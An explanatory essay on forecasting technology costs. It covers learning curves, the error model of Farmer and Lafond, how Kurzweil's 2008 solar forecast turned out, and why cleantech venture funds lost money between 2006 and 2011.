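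log(cost next year) = log(cost this year) + μ + noise

Here μ is the average yearly change, which is negative for an improving technology, and K is the standard deviation of the noise. In this model the shortage raises the starting point for every later year, and the forecast begins from the current price rather than from the old trend.

A forecast τ years ahead then goes wrong for two reasons. New shocks accumulate, which adds K²τ to the expected squared error. The forecaster has also estimated μ from only m past yearly changes, so the estimate has a variance of K²/m. Any mistake in it repeats every year, so over τ years it adds K²τ²/m. K is an estimate too, and correcting for that gives

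expected squared error = K² · (m − 1)/(m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m)

with the error measured as a difference of natural logarithms. The accumulated shocks dominate at short horizons. Once the forecast looks further ahead than the record reaches back, the mistake in μ matters more.

For solar panels K is 0.15, so a typical year departs from the trend by about 15%. The table applies the formula to that value. An entry of 2 means the actual cost would typically be about twice or half the forecast.

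| Past yearly changes (m) | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.96 | 3.20 | 8.34 |
| 15 | 1.52 | 1.94 | 3.02 |
| 33 | 1.45 | 1.75 | 2.41 |

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on the 53 technologies that had clearly improved. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each from only six years of data. The errors grew with the horizon as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicted, because a year of fast or slow improvement tends to be followed by another like it. Adding this correlation to the model made its predicted errors match the data at all horizons. For solar panels, with 33 yearly changes on record, the correlation raises the typical ten-year error from a factor of 1.75 to about 2.1. Forecasts from longer records had smaller errors, by roughly the amount expected if each technology's rate of improvement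 is stable.

Real forecasts would probably do worse. The researchers used the whole record, including the years they were about to forecast, to decide which technologies were improving, and left out the thirteen that were not. A forecaster in 1980 could not have known which to leave out. Beyond about eleven years, costs also tended to fall less than forecast, although few records are long enough to test this. Technologies that improved faster were also noisier, with K rising by about 0.76 for every unit of improvement rate, so the technologies that improve fastest are the hardest to predict.

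The method gives probabilities as well as single forecasts. Using data up to 2013, Farmer and Lafond estimated about a 5% chance that solar panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

### Coal, nuclear power and solar panels

Rates of improvement can differ widely even within one industry, such as electricity generation. The inflation-adjusted price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years with no long-term trend, and is now about what it was in 1890. Nuclear electricity in the United States became two or three times as expensive after the first commercial plants opened in the 1950s. The inflation-adjusted price of solar panels fell 2,330-fold, from $256 per watt in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) to $0.82 in 2013.

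The solar figures leave out installation and storage, so Farmer and Lafond do not present this as a comparison of the full cost of electricity. They do conclude that for coal, as for gas, the price of the fuel sets a cost floor that cheaper power plants cannot lower. Fuel makes up about 40% of the cost of coal-fired electricity, and typical plants already turn about a third of the heat into electricity, which leaves little room to burn less coal for the same output.

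Using one improvement rate for different technologies leads to large forecasting errors, especially if the rate comes from computing. Over 20 years, the chip rate of 46% a year gives about a 1,900-fold improvement, while 10% gives about 7-fold and 2% about 1.5-fold. A forecaster who applied the chip rate to a technology that improves 10% a year would overestimate its progress by a factor of about 290. The random error in a 20-year solar forecast based on solar's own history is only a factor of about three. The mistake is easy to miss at first, because after two years the three rates give 2.1-fold, 1.2-fold and 1.04-fold improvements.

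Smil's 46% can be misread as an ordinary yearly increase. He derives it from a doubling time of 18 months, which is correct for continuous compounding, but the equivalent yearly increase is 59%. Over 20 years, growing 59% a year gives a 10,000-fold improvement, while growing 46% a year gives a 1,900-fold one.

### Why a learning curve does not reveal its cause

Moore's law and Wright's law nearly tie in the hindcasts because, as Sahal showed, the two are equivalent when cumulative production grows exponentially. If it grows at rate g, then m = bg, where m is the speed of the cost decline rather than the number of yearly changes. Any cost that falls exponentially with time will then also fit Wright's law, with b = m/g, even if production did nothing to lower it.

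If a technology's cost falls 10% a year while its cumulative production grows 30% a year, then m is 0.105, g is 0.262 and b is 0.40, which is a learning rate of 24%. An analyst who plotted cost against production would find a clean learning curve even if every saving came from university research that would have happened anyway. The cause of the savings matters to a government deciding whether to subsidise production. If Wright's law describes the cause, paying for an early doubling of cumulative production brings the next 24% reduction forward, but if costs fall only with time, the subsidy buys more units without making them cheaper any sooner.

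Wright's law and a plain exponential trend can be told apart only when production stops growing at a steady rate, as happened in the Second World War. The wartime evidence suggests that production lowers prices. But Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, note that the exponential trend predicted prices in the same data about as well as Wright's law did. They consider it an open question which law forecasts better.

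Solar power may help to settle whether costs fall with time or, as Wright's law holds, with cumulative production. At current growth rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so growth has to slow before then, which would make the two forecasts diverge. If cost depends only on time, Baumgärtner and Farmer expect solar electricity to cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050. Wright's law, combined with plausible deployment paths, gives $12 to $15. This gap is small compared with the uncertainty in either forecast, so solar alone will probably not settle the question.

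### Do the rates stay constant?

Moore's law assumes that costs fall at a constant yearly rate, and Wright's law assumes a constant learning rate. The stability that Farmer and Lafond found is encouraging, but most of their records cover fewer than 25 years, and many of the technologies were still growing fast at the time.

A product's rate of improvement can drift because its parts improve at different speeds. Baumgärtner and Farmer split the cost of solar and wind farms into equipment and everything else, which is mainly installation. For solar, both have fallen about 12% a year since 1990. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, while the cost of installing them has not fallen, perhaps because bigger turbines are cheaper per watt but harder to put up. Suppose turbines and installation each start as half of a wind farm's cost. At first the total falls 2% a year. After 20 years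 the turbines are only about 31% of the remaining cost, and the total falls 1.2% a year, although neither part's rate has changed. The researchers expect wind electricity to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour.

Learning rates can also rise. *Non-Constant Learning Rates in Retrospective Experience Curve Analyses*, a study from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, examined eight energy technologies, including efficient lighting, fuel cells and home solar systems. For five of them, cost began to fall faster with each doubling of production. These changes correlated strongly with government programmes that promoted the technologies, although such programmes may also have picked technologies that were about to take off.

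Wang, Jakhmola and colleagues, in *The paradox of faster learning and slower cost reduction as technologies mature*, compared each technology with itself at different stages of growth. The learning rate rose in 35 of 49 records between the early years and the period of accelerating growth, but in only 10 of 17 between accelerating and steady growth, which is little better than chance. In that later transition, the yearly fall in cost sped up in only 6 of 19 records. The samples are small, and the records are not fully independent because several follow the same technology in different countries.

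Under the relation m = bg, cost reduction can slow even as the learning rate rises. If a young technology has a learning rate of 15% and its cumulative production grows 40% a year, its cost falls 7.6% a year. If the learning rate later rises to 20% but cumulative production grows only 15% a year, cost falls 4.4% a year. A forecaster who extended the earlier 7.6% decline would be too optimistic.

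## Why do forecasters carry computing's trends into other domains?

Forecasters apply computing's trends to other technologies for several reasons, even though a technology's own cost record is a better guide to its future than the record of chips. Some reclassify the technology as a kind of computing, some switch from one quantity to another, and some rely on a real resemblance to chips. Others want a plan that will persuade investors or governments, and nearly all know computing's curve better than any other. Ray Kurzweil's forecast that solar power would meet all the world's energy needs by about 2028 reflects most of these reasons, and enough time has passed to check it.

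### Calling solar power an information technology

Kurzweil set out his general theory, the law of accelerating returns, in his 2001 essay. It holds that technology evolves: engineers use the tools of one generation to build the next, success attracts more money, and new methods replace those that reach their limits. Kurzweil concluded that capability grows exponentially and that the growth rate itself rises. His evidence from computing was 49 twentieth-century calculating machines, whose speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001.

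The essay applied the law to technology in general. That claim is hard to defend, because most of the technologies in Farmer and Lafond's records improve far more slowly than chips and show no general acceleration. By 2008 Kurzweil was applying the law to information technologies, including solar power. He had studied energy with Google's co-founder Larry Page for an expert panel of American engineers, and Live Science reported the result in *Solar Power to Rule in 20 Years, Futurists Say*. The article defines an information technology as "one for which we can measure the information content". In *Expect exponential progress*, an op-ed in The Christian Science Monitor that April, Kurzweil gave a different argument, that the next solar panels would use nanotechnology, which he considered an information technology.

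The weakest reason is the theory that a technology improves exponentially once it can be described as information. Engineers could measure the information in a bridge's drawings, but bridges don't double in performance every year. Improvement depends on what a technology delivers. A chip delivers differences between states, which engineers can make smaller, while a solar panel delivers energy and needs area to catch the light. The feedback loops also differ. A reader commenting on the economics site Econlib (2008) pointed out that faster computers help people build faster computers, and asked what the equivalent was for solar power. Cheaper panels sell better, and larger production lowers their cost, but that loop needs a growing supply of buyers.

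### From cost per watt to panels in use

The law of accelerating returns concerns price-performance, meaning how much a dollar buys, but the solar forecast concerns how much solar power the world uses. Kurzweil moved from one to the other in a 2011 interview with the journalist Lauren Feeney. He said that a new iPhone was twice as good as one from two years earlier for half the cost, that the same was happening with solar energy, and that the amount of solar energy in the world was doubling every two years.

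Kurzweil's later figures show that solar capacity has grown much faster than solar prices have fallen. *How AI will transform physical world* (Kurzweil, 2024) reports that solar cells had become 99.7% cheaper per watt since 1975, while worldwide capacity had grown about 2 million times. That is a 333-fold fall in price, or 8.4 halvings, against about 21 doublings of capacity. Over those 49 years, the price halved every 5.8 years and capacity doubled every 2.3 years. If we treat capacity as a stand-in for cumulative production, the price fell by about 24% with each doubling, which is a normal learning rate.

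Forecasters have a sensible argument for extending computing's trends to other domains. In Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil*, Kurzweil says solar grows exponentially because the cost per watt is falling, and cheaper panels do sell better. But he also describes subsidies and political fights as noise around a smooth curve, even though subsidies paid for much of the early growth.

### How the solar forecast turned out

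If solar output doubles every two years, it grows 1,024-fold in 20 years. That is enough to supply all the world's energy only if solar already supplied about 0.1% of it in 2008. Kurzweil restated the forecast in the 2011 interview and in a 2016 talk, which Solar Power World reported in *Futurist Ray Kurzweil predicts solar industry dominance* (2016).

| Year of forecast | Solar's share of world energy, in Kurzweil's account | Doublings still needed | Year solar reaches 100% |
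|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | about 0.1% (implied) | 10 | 2028 |
| 2011 | 0.5% | 8, plus 2 for growing demand | 2031 |
| 2016 | 2% | 6 | 2028 |

In 2011 Kurzweil allowed two extra doublings because people would use more electricity in the meantime. In 2016 he dropped the extra doublings and described solar's market share, rather than its output, as doubling.

Kurzweil's starting shares were also too high. Solar generated 340 terawatt-hours in 2016, which was 1.4% of the world's electricity according to Low-Carbon Power's *10% of global electricity is generated from Solar in 2025/2026*. That is 1.2 exajoules, or about 0.2% of the world's total energy use, which was somewhat below 600 exajoules. The 2% in his talk is much closer to solar's share of electricity. Six doublings from 0.2% lead to about 14%.

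The growth part of the forecast held up well for a decade. In Fortune, Geoff Colvin calculated that doubling every two years from about 7 gigawatts in 2007 would bring solar capacity to 448 gigawatts in 2019 (*Solar power is “the new king of electricity”*, 2020). The International Energy Agency's estimate for that year was 633. Growth was slower from 2015 to 2025, when solar output rose from 256 to 2,778 terawatt-hours, doubling every 2.9 years, according to Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026). With a doubling every two years, it would have reached about 8,200.

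Kramer and Haigh, two analysts at the oil company Shell, had predicted roughly this slower pace from the history of energy. They wrote *No quick switch to low-carbon energy* (2009) in response to people who thought energy systems could change as fast as information technology. According to Shell's summary in *Growing pains* (2009), they found that even successful energy technologies took about 30 years to get from the first pilot plants to 1% of world supply, growing 26% a year on average. At that rate, supply doubles every three years, so a 1,000-fold increase takes 30 years instead of 20. Solar output grew 27% a year between 2015 and 2025.

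Kurzweil was also right that solar would compete on cost, though his date was probably too early. In 2008 he said this could happen within five years. The International Energy Agency said in October 2020 that solar was consistently cheaper than new coal or gas plants in most countries. That comparison leaves out the cost of supplying power at night. In the first half of 2026 solar met more than 25% of world electricity demand between 11:00 and 14:00 and almost none between 20:00 and 05:00, according to pv magazine's *Battery boom brings round-the-clock solar closer, Ember says* (2026).

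The forecast got both the share and the date wrong. For solar to reach 100% of the world's energy in 2028 on the forecast schedule, it should supply half in 2026. Solar supplied 8.7% of electricity in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026), and just over 10% in the first half of 2026. Its 2025 output was 10 exajoules, about 1.7% of the world's total energy of a little over 600 exajoules.

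The 1.7% somewhat understates solar's contribution. Evans and Nam (2026) explain in *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source of new* that the total counts all the energy in coal, oil and gas, although about two-thirds of the world's energy is lost as waste heat. If only 200 exajoules do useful work, solar's share is about 5%, and it would still have to grow 20-fold in three years to meet the 2028 date.

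### Why a share cannot keep doubling

Solar output can double for as long as people keep building, but solar's share of energy cannot pass 100%. Morris (2016), in *Ray Kurzweil*, noted that six doublings of 2% come to 128%. A share on an S-curve also takes longer to double as it rises, well before it reaches 100%. The ratio of solar to all other energy can keep doubling. If that ratio doubles every three years from 2025, when solar had 1.7% of total energy, solar reaches 50% around 2043 and 90% around 2052. If the share itself doubled every three years, it would reach 100% in 2043.

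Solar output rose more than ninefold between 2016 and 2026, but its share of electricity rose only about sevenfold, because the world used more electricity. Solar's early sales are the easiest. It already meets 58% of Dutch demand at 13:00, so another panel there competes mostly with other panels unless someone stores its output. Electricity makes up only about 22% of the energy that final users consume, so for solar to grow much further, people must replace furnaces, boilers and engines, which last for decades.

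The economist Arnold Kling objected to the forecast on Econlib in March 2008, a few weeks after Kurzweil made it. He distrusted a model that predicted solar's growth only from its past growth. He argued that the doubling would stop if nobody found an efficient solar technology that worked at large scale, and that solar use should grow even faster if somebody did. He thought it would take great luck for solar to average a doubling every two years for 20 years.

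Kling was right about the 20 years, and his point that a trend needs a cause still holds. But growth ran at roughly Kurzweil's pace for about a decade and then slowed. Kling's two cases, in which growth either stopped or sped up for good, did not allow for this. His own forecasts, which he called intuition, were mixed. He expected large-scale solar power within 15 to 25 years, which was reasonable, but he thought it would probably come from bio-engineered organisms. He also thought wind would never become economical, but it supplied 8.4% of the world's electricity in 2025.

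In his 2024 essay, Kurzweil asked why solar did not yet dominate. He blamed the cost and efficiency of panels and batteries, and described progress in finding better materials as achingly slow. In 2008 he had expected new materials to make solar advance like computing. He now expects AI to find them, but gives no date for solar. He cites a Google system, GNoME, that raised the number of known stable inorganic compounds from about 20,000 to 421,000. This again changes the quantity being measured, since a longer list of compounds does not make a panel cheaper until someone manufactures one of them at scale.

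### What solar cells and DNA share with chips

Some technologies in other domains are related to computing. Most solar cells, like chips, start as thin slices of purified silicon, so panel makers could borrow materials and methods from the chip industry. DNA stores information in a sequence of four chemical letters, so reading it means telling states apart, as in computing.

The best reason to expect a fast trend in another technology is that it shares production steps with computing, but this applies only to the shared steps. Solar panels and chips both use purified silicon, but only chips benefit from shrinking, which gave them most of their gains. Halving the area of a circuit lets a chip maker get two circuits from the same silicon, while halving the area of a solar cell halves its power. This helps explain why solar panels have become cheaper much more slowly than transistors.

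Kurzweil's favourite comparison for solar was the Human Genome Project. Halfway through its 15 years, he wrote in 2008, researchers had collected only 1% of the genome, but the amount of data was doubling every year, and seven more doublings take 1% past 100%. The project finished two years early. The solar forecast uses the same arithmetic for a different kind of task. The genome has a fixed length and needs sequencing only once, whereas energy demand keeps growing and the world has to generate electricity every day. New power plants also have to compete with existing ones, while new genome data had nothing to displace.

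In 2011 Kurzweil told Feeney that medicine had also become an information technology and would be a million times more powerful for the same cost in 20 years. Reading genes is closely related to computing, but treating a patient involves changing what cells do inside a body, and having the information in DNA does not make those cells respond any faster.

### Moore's law as a plan

People who want change also use Moore's law as a model to copy. Trellis' *A Moore's Law for Renewable Energy* argues that the law held partly because the industry believed it. Engineers and investors knew when the next doubling was due and organised their work around it. Moore told a television interviewer in 2005 that his law had become something of a self-fulfilling prophecy. The article proposes a "4/7 Rule" for energy, under which solar's share of world energy doubles every four years from 2010 to 2050 and wind's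 every seven.

This borrows from computing more carefully than Kurzweil does. It copies the idea of a shared timetable but takes its rates from the record of energy technologies, including a 20% fall in cost with each doubling of capacity. Solar has grown faster than the rule so far, with its share of total energy rising about eightfold between 2016 and 2025, or doubling every three years. But nothing suggests that anybody was following the rule, so solar's growth isn't evidence that timetables cause growth. A timetable also can't create room for improvement where physics leaves little. Venture investors who expected clean energy to behave like the chip industry lost a great deal of money.

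The best-known policy version is the Carbon Law, under which the world halves its greenhouse gas emissions every decade, a cut of about 6.7% a year. Its main advocates were Johan Rockström, director of the Stockholm Resilience Centre, and Johan Falk, who had worked for the chip maker Intel. Rockström predicted that most people would "simply surf along a sustainable journey" without noticing.

In *Seeing Carbon Through Silicon* (2019), Anne Pasek, who studies energy and culture, argues that the advocates misread the history of chips. Moore's forecast could easily have failed. It came true because the American military paid for small chips, companies changed their research plans, and the industry later agreed on formal roadmaps. Shrinking also improved chips in a way that it cannot improve power grids or solar panels. Pasek illustrates the difference with aircraft. If they had followed Moore's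 law, a flight from New York to Stockholm would carry 120 million passengers and take eight minutes. Her main complaint is political. The forecasts imply that technology will cut emissions without citizens having to act, whereas she expects decarbonisation to be expensive and to involve conflict over who pays.

Pasek is right about the physics, but it matters less than she implies, because solar costs kept falling and solar output kept growing exponentially without any shrinking. Her doubts about emissions have held up better. Wind and solar output grew 18% in 2025, but coal, oil and gas use all reached record highs and carbon dioxide emissions from energy rose 1.1%. Fast growth in clean supply does not by itself reduce emissions, because the new supply can add to fossil fuels instead of replacing them. Advocates who cite growth in clean supply as evidence of falling emissions are substituting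 one quantity for another, much as Kurzweil did.

Writers still use computing as a template for other technologies. In *We Should Think Exponentially About Climate Technology, And Act On That* (2025), Maaike Witteveen of the consultancy Systemiq argues that people readily imagine AI scaling exponentially and should think about climate technology in the same way. This is a fair call for ambition, but a forecast for heat pumps needs a growth rate, which can't be taken from AI.

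### The curves people remember

Forecasters who look for a precedent tend to find a technology that improved quickly, because such technologies are better known. Moore's law is a familiar name for progress in computing, but no such name exists for the trend in refined sugar prices. Hardly anyone who predicts the future of batteries cites the technologies that showed no improvement in Farmer and Lafond's data.

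People also remember successful forecasts better than failed ones. Colvin began a 2020 article by declaring that Kurzweil "was right—again". The article compares Kurzweil's implied capacity figures with the outcome but omits his claim that solar would meet all energy needs by 2028. It also says that solar's performance had been doubling every two years, when its capacity had. Morris, writing in the same magazine in 2016, thought a 100% share extremely unlikely but still recommended taking Kurzweil seriously because of his other predictions. Those predictions should be checked separately, and even a good record on computers would be little evidence that he can forecast the growth of power plants.

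Kurzweil argued in 2001 that people reject such forecasts because any exponential looks straight over a short stretch, so they extend the recent pace and underestimate long-run growth. This is plausible and may well explain why many people dismissed solar power when it was small. But it only helps a forecaster who already knows that the quantity is growing exponentially and how fast it doubles.

Solar's share since 2016 shows that exponential forecasts can overcorrect for linear thinking. Morris described analysts who would see a share rise from 0.5% to 2% in four years and add half a percentage point a year, which gives 7% by 2026. Kurzweil's doubling gives 64%. The actual share was about 10% of electricity and under 2% of all energy. The linear forecast was much closer, even though solar output did grow exponentially, because Kurzweil's doubling time was too short and he applied it to solar's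 share rather than its output.

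## Why did cleantech venture investors lose their money?

Venture capital firms buy stakes in young companies and hope to sell them at a large profit. Between 2006 and 2011 they put more than $25 billion into clean energy technology, or cleantech, and lost over half of it. Many had correctly bet that solar power would get much cheaper. But the solar start-ups they backed were mostly trying to replace ordinary panels, so each fall in the price of those panels made the start-ups less likely to survive.

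### How a venture fund works

*Venture Capital and Cleantech* (Gaddy, Sivaram and O'Sullivan, 2016) explains that a venture fund usually lasts ten years. Outside investors supply the money, and the fund's managers spend about five years buying stakes in ten to twenty start-ups and the next five selling those stakes. They sell, or exit, when another company buys the start-up or when the start-up offers shares to the public. The managers typically keep 20% of the proceeds once the outside investors have their capital back.

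Start-ups raise money in rounds. A seed round brings in up to about $1 million, the A and B rounds around $10 million each, and later rounds $10 million to $100 million or more. If a company has not exited within three to five years of a major round, the venture fund managers will probably write it off and stop funding it.

Most start-ups fail, so one or two winners have to make up for the losses on the rest. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of ten start-ups and wants to triple its money. If eight return nothing and one returns $10 million, the last has to return $290 million, or 29 times the investment. Gaddy and colleagues assume that first-round investors own about 12% of a company at exit, so the winner would have to be worth about $2.4 billion. A company that grew steadily into a sound $100 million business would return only $12 million, far less than the $290 million the fund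 needs.

### Why energy seemed to fit

In 2007 John Doerr, a partner at the Silicon Valley firm Kleiner Perkins, told an audience that green technology was "bigger than the Internet" and might be the century's biggest economic opportunity. The market was large, and rising energy prices made green technology more attractive. American electricity prices rose 38% between 2002 and 2008, and petrol prices roughly quadrupled between 1998 and 2008. Congress had passed tax credits for solar and wind power in 2005, and Germany paid generously for renewable electricity. Several solar companies had recently gone public, including First Solar, whose late-2006 offering raised hopes of billion-dollar exits.

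Investors also had precedents in chips and biotechnology, where venture capital had turned laboratory discoveries into profitable companies. Energy looked like the next such field. Cleantech start-ups raised $1.75 billion in 2006 and more than $5 billion in 2008. Over the same period, the number of companies raising a first round rose from 16 to over 100, according to an article by the researchers that Clean Energy Trust reprinted.

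In *Venture Capital and Clean Technology*, Kenney and Hargadon doubt that the comparison with computing was sound. They argue that venture capital needs fast-growing markets, products that a small company can scale up quickly, and large, early pay-offs. In computing, each success in personal computers also created demand for other new companies, which made disk drives, software and network equipment. Clean technologies, by contrast, share little beyond their purpose. Researchers who compared the supply chains of six of them, including solar panels, wind turbines and electric meters, found almost no overlap, so success in one would do little for start-ups in another. Even within electric cars, Tesla bought its battery cells from Panasonic, an established Japanese company, rather than from a start-up.

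### What the investments returned

Gaddy and colleagues collected public records of start-ups that raised a first round (an A round) between 2006 and 2011, and followed them to the end of 2014. They compared cleantech with software and with medical technology, mainly drugs and biotechnology. Investors had put similar amounts per company into all three fields at similar stages.

The researchers filled gaps in the records with assumptions. If a company's sale price was undisclosed, they assumed that investors got exactly their money back, which is probably generous, since investors tend to advertise good sales. About 90% of the companies had neither closed nor reached an exit. The researchers counted these companies as failed and worth nothing if they had raised no money for three years, and left out those that had raised money more recently because their outcomes were still unknown.

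More than 90% of the cleantech companies that raised a first round after 2007 failed to return even the original investment. From 2008 onwards, cleantech had the lowest share of companies that broke even of the three fields. Returns differed greatly between types of cleantech company:

| Type of cleantech start-up | What investors got back per dollar |
|---|---|
| Energy software, including software-based devices | about $3.50 |
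| Financing and building projects with proven technology | about 25 cents |
| Other, such as recycling and energy audits | about 20 cents |
| New materials, chemicals and processes | about 17 cents |
| Hardware integration (new combinations of existing parts) | 5 cents |

In first-round investments alone, investors lost over $600 million on companies with new materials and processes and $500 million on hardware integrators. The $25 billion figure covers all rounds, and the paper documents that larger loss in much less detail.

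The cleantech companies of 2010 earned investors 45% a year with Nest Labs included and lost them 23% a year without it. Nest made a thermostat that learned its owner's habits, and Google bought the company for $3.2 billion in 2014, when a 12% stake would have been worth $384 million. Removing the best company makes any venture portfolio look worse, so this alone doesn't prove much. But Nest succeeded as a software company, so its success is weak evidence about the prospects of a new solar material.

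The three-year rule probably overstates the failure rate in later years. A company that raised its first round in 2011 and a second in 2013 drops out of the sample, while one that raised nothing after 2011 stays in as a failure. The rule also suits software better than energy, where development takes longer. The researchers defend it by noting that 80% of the companies that returned their investors' money had never gone more than three years without funding. They applied the same rule to all three fields, so the comparison between fields is more reliable than the 90% figure.

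The results also look too good because the researchers used the first share price to value companies that went public. Amyris, which used engineered microbes to turn sugarcane into diesel, sold its first shares at over $17, and by 2016 they traded at less than a tenth of that. Early investors who sold in time did well at the expense of the shareholders who bought from them.

Venture investors expect 80% to 90% of early investments to fail, so cleantech's failure rate was only somewhat worse than normal. The bigger problem was that successes outside software were too few and too small to cover the failures. The ten largest cleantech exits still returned 8.6 times the first-round money, against 11.6 times for software and 4.2 times for medicine. Gaddy and colleagues conclude that even fund managers who knew the winners in advance would have preferred software or medicine to cleantech, because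 the medical exits were larger in dollars and would have earned the managers more. The funds' outside investors, however, would have done better in cleantech than in medicine.

### Four companies

Solyndra made solar panels out of cylindrical tubes coated with a thin film of copper, indium, gallium and selenium (CIGS). The film needed no silicon, which was expensive at the time. The US government guaranteed about $500 million of loans to the company, but conventional panels became too cheap for Solyndra to match, and it filed for bankruptcy in 2011.

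Nanosolar used the same material on flat, flexible sheets, hoping to make lightweight panels with cheap processing. It never reached the scale of the silicon manufacturers and had shut down by 2013.

KiOR had a catalyst that turned wood and other plant waste into a substitute for petrol and diesel. It went public in 2011 and filed for bankruptcy in 2014. Its first commercial plant, in Mississippi, never came close to its planned output. Oil cost about $100 a barrel for most of KiOR's time as a public company, so cheap oil does not explain the failure.

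Better Place raised nearly $1 billion to sell electric cars and build a network of stations where drivers could charge them or swap an empty battery for a full one. The components already worked, but the company had to pay for the network before it had many customers, and too few drivers bought the cars. It went bankrupt in 2013.

### How solar investors lost while solar panels got cheaper

An investor in 2007 who expected solar panels to keep getting cheaper was right. *Climate VC fundraising is on track for its worst year since 2015* (Rozmaryn, 2026) cites International Renewable Energy Agency figures showing that the average cost of large solar projects fell about 90% between 2010 and 2023, or roughly 16% a year. Yet CIGS solar start-ups such as Solyndra, Nanosolar and Miasole struggled or failed in the early years of that decline.

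A start-up with a new kind of solar panel has to beat the price of ordinary panels when its factory opens, which may be years after the founders made their plan. Suppose it expects to make panels for 30% less than today's price and needs five years to build up production. If ordinary panels get 10% cheaper each year, their long-run average, they will cost 41% less by then. The start-up's panels will be more expensive, and its plan will fail even if the technology works as promised.

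Wright's law also makes it hard for a new solar technology to compete with silicon. If a newcomer's panels cost twice as much as silicon ones and their cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, the newcomer has to increase its cumulative production almost ninefold to reach the price at which silicon started. Buyers will not pay extra for the same electricity, so the newcomer sells at a loss throughout, and silicon gets cheaper in the meantime.

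As solar panels became cheaper, most of the gains went to the people who bought them. An investor who extrapolates unit cost can predict what customers will pay, but not which company will make the product or whether that company will earn a profit.

Thin film was not hopeless, since First Solar still sells panels made from another thin-film material, cadmium telluride. But the company had a long head start. An investment firm backed by John Walton, of the Walmart family, bought its predecessor in 1999, seven years before First Solar went public.

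### Physics or finance?

Gaddy and colleagues give four reasons why start-ups based on new science were a poor fit for venture capital: they were slow to develop, expensive to scale up, low-margin and hard to sell to a larger company. Cheap natural gas, a credit crisis and a flood of Chinese solar panels also contributed to the losses. Some of these causes come from the physical nature of energy technologies, and others from how investors financed them or from bad timing.

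Scale-up in cleantech is slow and expensive mostly for physical reasons. A software company can test a new version on real users in an afternoon, but a chemical process that works in a flask can fail in a large reactor, where heat and materials move differently, and the only way to find out is to build one. Cleantech companies often raised hundreds of millions of dollars for factories while they were still developing the technology. Gaddy and colleagues estimate that finding out whether a cleantech investment could succeed cost about ten times as much as in software.

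Thin margins also have a partly physical cause. A faster chip can do things that a slower one can't, so its maker can charge more, while a kilowatt-hour from a new solar cell does exactly what one from a coal plant does, so the cell's maker can compete only on price. Thin margins leave a company little money for research.

Cleantech start-ups had few buyers because of how the energy industry is structured. Large drug companies buy small ones once a drug has passed some important trials, long before it goes on sale, so investors get their money back without financing a factory. Utilities seldom buy start-ups this way. Gaddy told E&E News that utilities are averse to risk because they have to keep the power on, and that clean energy is "nice to have" for them. Oil companies were also leaving the field. Shell stopped investing in wind and solar in 2009, and BP left the solar business in 2011.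 But the shortage of buyers is probably only part of the explanation for investors' losses, because the measured difference is small. Other companies bought 6% of medical start-ups on good terms, compared with just under 4% of cleantech ones.

The ten-year fund is a purely financial constraint. According to Global Venturing, Shikhar Ghosh and Ramana Nanda of Harvard Business School warned in 2010 that clean energy would need radically restructured venture funds. Two years after the peak of the boom, they already saw investors moving towards software, storage and energy efficiency.

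The credit crisis of 2008 closed the stock market to young companies just as cleantech companies needed money for factories. The journalist Daniel Primack argued that investors had been betting that the public would become as enthusiastic about cleantech shares as it had been about internet shares in the 1990s. When the market closed, they had to keep funding expensive companies they had planned to sell. Software and medical start-ups did better through the same crisis, so it cannot be the main cause, though it did the most damage to companies that had to build factories.

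Cheap gas from fracking lowered the price that clean electricity had to beat, and a surplus of Chinese factories pushed down solar panel prices sharply. Both were hard to foresee in detail, but an investor who believed in exponential cost trends should have expected panels to get cheaper. The price drop that ruined Solyndra was a faster version of the trend that had attracted investors to solar.

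### Critics of the venture study

Jigar Shah, who founded the solar company SunEdison, agreed that the investments had done badly but disagreed about the lesson. In a reply that Unreasonable Group republished, Shah argued that most cleantech companies earned gross margins below 30%, so fast growth forced them to keep raising money. Such companies resemble builders, who normally borrow against each project. Shah expected American solar and wind farms alone to attract more than $60 billion of this project finance in 2016, and thought venture capital should support those projects by funding useful additions. Shah's example was NextTracker, which makes devices that turn solar panels to follow the sun. A venture firm invested $25 million in it in December 2014, and the manufacturer Flex bought the company ten months later for $330 million.

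Shah's view fits the solar record better than the hopes of 2006, since solar became cheap while companies built huge numbers of ordinary panels. But that record does not show that financing projects is a good business for venture funds. Start-ups in that business returned only 25 cents on the dollar in the study, and Shah advised leaving most of the financing to lenders.

The study's dates also exclude Tesla, the most famous success of the period, because it raised its first round, of $7.5 million, in 2004. Tesla was worth $1.6 billion when it went public in 2010, so a 12% stake would have brought first-round investors $192 million, about 26 times their money. Adding Tesla would raise the hardware integrators' return from 5 cents on the dollar to about 41 cents, but the group would still have lost more than half its money.

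### The government's loans

The US Energy Department's loan programme, which Solyndra made notorious, has lost little overall. By September 2025 it had paid out $49.0 billion and received $17.3 billion in principal and $6.2 billion in interest, according to the US Department of Energy's *Portfolio*. It put its actual and expected losses at $1.03 billion, or 2.1% of the money paid out. Solyndra's $500 million would be about half of that. The programme helped finance Tesla's first large factory and the first five American solar farms above 100 megawatts, according to the EFI Foundation's *Three Big Ideas for Modernizing DOE’s Loan Programs*.

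This is good evidence that lenders could finance clean energy without heavy losses. But lenders collect only interest when a project succeeds and get paid before shareholders when it fails, so we would expect them to choose safer projects and lose less than venture investors. The interest figure also doesn't include what the government paid to borrow the money.

The low loss rate may not last either, because many of the loans are recent. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the office had sent out more money in the last months of the Biden administration than in the previous fifteen years, according to PV Tech's *DOE scraps billions of Biden-era clean energy loans*. The department has since cancelled some of those loans.

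### Was demand the real problem?

Van den Heuvel and Popp (2022), in *The Role of Venture Capital and Governments in Clean Energy*, used more years of data to challenge the idea that clean energy failed because it needs a lot of capital. They examined 149,358 American companies founded between 2000 and 2020 in clean energy, electric vehicles, computing and biotechnology.

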